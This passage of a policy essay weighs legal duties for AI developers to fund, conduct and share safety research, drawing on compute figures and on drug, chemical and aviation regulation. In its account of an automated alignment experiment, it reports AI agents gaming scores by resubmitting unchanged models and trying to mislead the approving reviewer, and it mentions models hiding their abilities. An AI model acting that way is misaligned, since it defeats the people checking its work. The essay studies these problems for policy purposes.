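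Conference papers reveal little about what companies do in private, so the third row is the most relevant. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers track how they divide their computing power. Safety work used about 6 percent of the company's computing power for research between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety, and it misses research that depends more on staff than on computing power, such as interviewing weapons experts. Staff numbers would help, but they are hard to compare because the same engineer may improve a filter one month and train a new model the next.

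None of these figures proves that 6 percent is too little. By Silva's count, the share of conference papers on safety has grown almost thirteenfold in five years without any legal duty to do the research. A company could also spend 30 percent on safety without solving any safety problems.

A better test is whether serious dangers remain that nobody can yet reduce enough. The drafters of the EU Code named one such gap, the security needed for a model that can automate state-level cyberattacks. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave five of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years, even if governments and companies adopted practical mitigations. Some of those five, including inequality and environmental harm, need new policies more than technical safeguards. But developers' own research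 could help with others, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. I think this is fairly good evidence that the world needs more mitigation research, but much weaker evidence about how much more.

The growth in papers is also uneven, with researchers working mostly on problems that a computer can score. Silva found that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, and only 11 percent mention harms that affect society directly.

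### Would a duty produce anything useful?

Compulsory research can produce unexpected findings. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the diabetes drug Jardiance in 2014, it required the manufacturer to finish a trial meant to rule out harm to the heart. In 2015 the trial found that patients taking the drug were 38 percent less likely to die of cardiovascular causes than those taking a placebo.

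A legal duty to do research can also lead to compliance only on paper. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance alongside "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An AI developer required to do safety research might likewise choose safe topics and avoid finding anything that would delay a launch. Lawmakers can respond by requiring results that outsiders can check, though this only works for some kinds of research.

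The August 2026 experiment is the best evidence of which kinds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten failures to fix in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write up a training method, train the model for about half an hour and get a score on several tests. It then posted the result for the other agents to build on. The researchers rejected methods that made a model significantly less capable. They also kept one test hidden, to catch methods that only improved the scores the agents could see. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better on that test than the original model.

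Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in price is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips for training, while one researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200.

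If the filter cost $6 million to develop instead of $10 million, either Alder or Cedar could gain $2 million by developing it alone. A duty to do the research would then be easy to meet and mostly unnecessary.

The case for a duty to share weakens more slowly. Without sharing, each company would spend $6 million on the same discovery. Sharing would save Alder $6 million and cost Cedar $3 million, so it would still be worthwhile. If the price of research fell to $1 million, sharing would save Alder less than it cost Cedar, and lawmakers could reasonably impose no duty on either company, at least if Alder could be trusted to do the research.

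All this applies only to failures that someone can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise. Automated research on them could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Even in the August experiment, where the scoring was clear, 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

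A company could therefore meet a badly designed duty with cheap automated work on familiar tests. For example, its agents might improve a jailbreak score from 96 to 97 percent while nobody studied whether its model hides its abilities. A research duty would do the most good if it covered the problems that agents can't yet score, including how to invent the tests.

### What a duty would cost

Alder's risk estimate gives a rough idea of the benefit. Replacing the old filter with Cedar's would lower the estimate by 0.144 nerve agent attacks a year, which would save the public $144 million a year if each attack did $1 billion of damage. Developing and sharing the filter costs $13 million once, counting Cedar's lost lead. Even if Alder has overestimated the number of attackers a hundredfold, the filter would pay for itself in about nine years.

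Few safeguards will look that good. Some are also expensive to run. OpenAI's new safety monitoring, for example, adds about 20 percent in computing overhead (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A developer that received such a method for free might still not use it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models what customers would give up if a developer used more computing power for safety. It covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating all coding to beating top experts at nearly everything. In the model, a regulator lets the developer withhold 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received in that period, about two months' worth, and use the computing power for safety instead. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent if it started at 75 percent, and to 14 percent if it started at 25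 percent.

Those figures can't show that a duty would work, because Gan assumes that safety research reduces the danger. The model is more useful for deciding when a duty should begin and where the computing power should come from. Knowledge that arrives early lowers the risk at every later stage, so a duty that begins after a crisis would miss much of the benefit. Gan also finds that taking computing power from research on stronger models can harm customers less than taking it from the services they use. This would be the case for one leading developer, based on its 2026 accounts, where at least 73 percent of compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers.

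I think the most serious objection to a duty to share is that it could stop the research it is meant to spread. In the earlier case where customers reward safety, Cedar makes $2 million by developing the filter. If the law then makes Cedar hand it over for free, Cedar loses the $7 million that its lead was worth and ends up $5 million down. It would have done better to wait for Alder. Sharing can also create antitrust problems and leak information to attackers, but careful rules on who receives what can keep those problems fairly small. Any duty to share for free reduces the incentive to do the research, so a duty to share needs to come with payment.

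### Five designs

Lawmakers could write a stronger duty in several ways, and each would produce a different kind of knowledge.

| Design | What it would produce | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of spending | More research on topics the company chooses | Relabel ordinary research as safety |
| Studies that a regulator orders | Answers to specific questions about a risk | Start late or run a weak study |
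| Compulsory sharing with compensation | Wider use of tests and methods that already exist | Inflate the bill or hand over poor documentation |
| Protected confidential reports | Early warnings about failures | Report trivial events and leave out the embarrassing ones |
| Public research that developers pay for | Open research and methods that anyone can use | Lobby over topics or restrict access to models |

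### A fixed share of spending

Bengio and colleagues made the best-known proposal of this kind in a paper whose final version appeared in *Science* in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on ensuring safety and ethical use. The list includes making models honest, understanding how they work internally, and testing them for dangerous abilities. The proposal was an appeal rather than a draft law, and it covered much more than filters.

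Devoting a third of research compute to safety would mean about five and a half times as much safety work as at Anthropic's July rate. If total research compute stayed the same, all other research would shrink by 29 percent. A change that large would tempt companies to count legal reviews or routine product testing as "ethical use".

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that developers spend at least 25 percent of all their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. They could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at around 5 percent while regulators worked out the details. The group doubts that a regulator could ever reliably separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, since most projects do some of both.

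Compulsory publication makes the distinction less important. If Alder used its safety quota to develop a faster training method, it would pay the full cost and then have to give the method to Cedar. The free-rider problem that discourages useful safety research would discourage this kind of cheating too. Developers would also have to share their results as well as spend the required amount. The drawback is that Alder wouldn't want to reveal its best model's code, so it might run its safety experiments on a less relevant model.

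The percentages in these proposals are shares of different totals. If a company used 60 of every 100 chips for research, 6 percent of its research chips would be fewer than four, a third would be 20, and a quarter of all its chips would be 25. The AI Futures Project would also reserve 70 of the 100 for customers, leaving five for making models more capable. Its proposal mainly aims to slow development, so the full version goes much further than a research duty.

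A regulator could at least check how many chips a company uses for each kind of work. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job, publish the totals every two weeks and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects, with an outside auditor checking the figures. They suggest that companies start by putting these disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks, which would make a false report punishable in California.

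Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error wouldn't matter much for a 25 percent floor, but it would exceed a 5 percent one. They also count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it makes them safer too. Cedar's filter would probably pass as safety work, but a training method that made a model both more honest and more useful would not.

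A law could also make the duty conditional. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. A conditional duty would avoid burdening companies whose models pose no unsolved problem, but the research would start later, which by Gan's reasoning would make it less valuable.

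### Studies that a regulator orders

Since 2007, the FDA has been able to order a drug company to study a serious risk after the drug is on sale. The FDA must first conclude that ordinary reports of side effects and its own monitoring won't be enough to assess the risk. The company agrees to a timetable, and fines for continuing violations can reach $10 million in a single proceeding.

Drug companies have a mixed record of completing the studies they owe after approval. In a 2017 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies that companies had to do or had agreed to do after drug approvals in 2009 and 2010. After five or six years, companies had finished just over half of them and hadn't started about a fifth. Companies have little reason to hurry when they are already selling the drug.

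With a similar power, the AI Office could order Cedar to find out why its filter fails more often in Finnish. This is the only design that lets someone other than the developer choose the question, so it is the best protection against developers researching only safe topics. It would also suit AI better in one way, because testing a filter takes weeks rather than years. But six years is a very long time in AI, so the order would need a short deadline and a real consequence for missing it, such as a restriction on the model. The AI Office would also need more experts to know what to ask.

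### Shared data with compensation

The EU's chemicals law, known as REACH, requires companies to register the substances they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Companies registering the same substance have to share the results of tests on vertebrate animals, so that nobody repeats them, and newcomers pay a fair share of the cost. If they can't agree, the European Chemicals Agency can let the newcomer use the data anyway, and the owner can claim that share in court.

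By the last main deadline in 2018, companies had filed about 88,000 registrations for about 21,500 substances, or roughly four per substance, so a company could often share the cost of tests instead of running them all itself. But German authorities reported in 2018 that about a third of the files they examined on high-volume chemicals didn't meet the legal requirements. The EU later raised the minimum share of files that the agency must check from 5 to 20 percent.

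If Alder paid half of the $10 million cost, Cedar would only break even, because it would spend a net $5 million, save $8 million and lose $3 million worth of its lead. It would have no reason to risk a project that might fail. A law for AI would therefore have to compensate companies for the lost lead as well as the research, and companies would surely exaggerate how much their lead was worth.

REACH also makes companies share evidence about whether a chemical is dangerous, not methods for making it safer. The closest equivalent for AI would be requiring Cedar to share its test requests rather than its filter. That would be a sensible place to start, because Alder could find out how bad its filter was, Cedar would keep most of its lead, and a safety institute could hold the dangerous requests.

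### Confidential reports

American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before passing the reports on. The aviation regulator can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

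People have sent in more than two million reports. The regulator also says a joint safety program with industry, which relied heavily on shared data, helped cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and training contributed too, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting.

Collecting warnings doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that records from before the crash showed 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a commercial plane and a helicopter had come within about a mile of each other there, with less than 400 feet between them vertically.

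An AI version would fill the gap around near misses. Alder could report that an alarm had locked thieves out of its servers, and a neutral body could warn Cedar about the contractor without naming Alder. Protection from penalties makes sense because the embarrassing reports are the ones other companies need. That protection wouldn't give Cedar any more reason to share its filter, which isn't embarrassing. Whoever received the reports would also need a duty to pass on the lessons.

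### A levy and a prize

Governments could also tax developers and pay for the research themselves. If six developers each had $10 billion in revenue, a 0.5% levy would raise $300 million a year, about fifteen times the size of Britain's Alignment Project. Everyone who benefits would contribute, so no company would lose ground by funding research before its rivals did, and the researchers would have no competitive lead to protect. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of a tax on AI chips to fund safety research.

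Companies sometimes give money without being legally required to. Anthropic has committed 5 percent of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). But a voluntary fund can spend its money on good causes other than safety research, and competitors that give nothing benefit equally from any safety research it does support.

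The weakness of public research is that it depends on developers for access. A university can't study why Cedar's filter works if Cedar refuses access, and a fund that needs developers' cooperation may avoid questions they dislike. Lawmakers would have to combine the levy with a right for researchers to test the models, perhaps like the free access that the EU Code gives independent evaluators.

Some of the money could go to developers. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to pay for a product that meets a set standard. Suppose the fund offered $6 million for the first filter that misses fewer than five in a thousand requests on a secret test, on condition that the winner license it to other developers for free. Cedar would net $1 million, even after losing its lead. It couldn't win by relabeling engineers or sending the same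 document to ten academics. It might still tune the filter to the test, so the institute running the competition would have to keep changing the requests.

A prize needs a measurable goal. For a danger such as a model that hides its abilities, the fund would first have to pay people to devise a convincing test, and they might not succeed.
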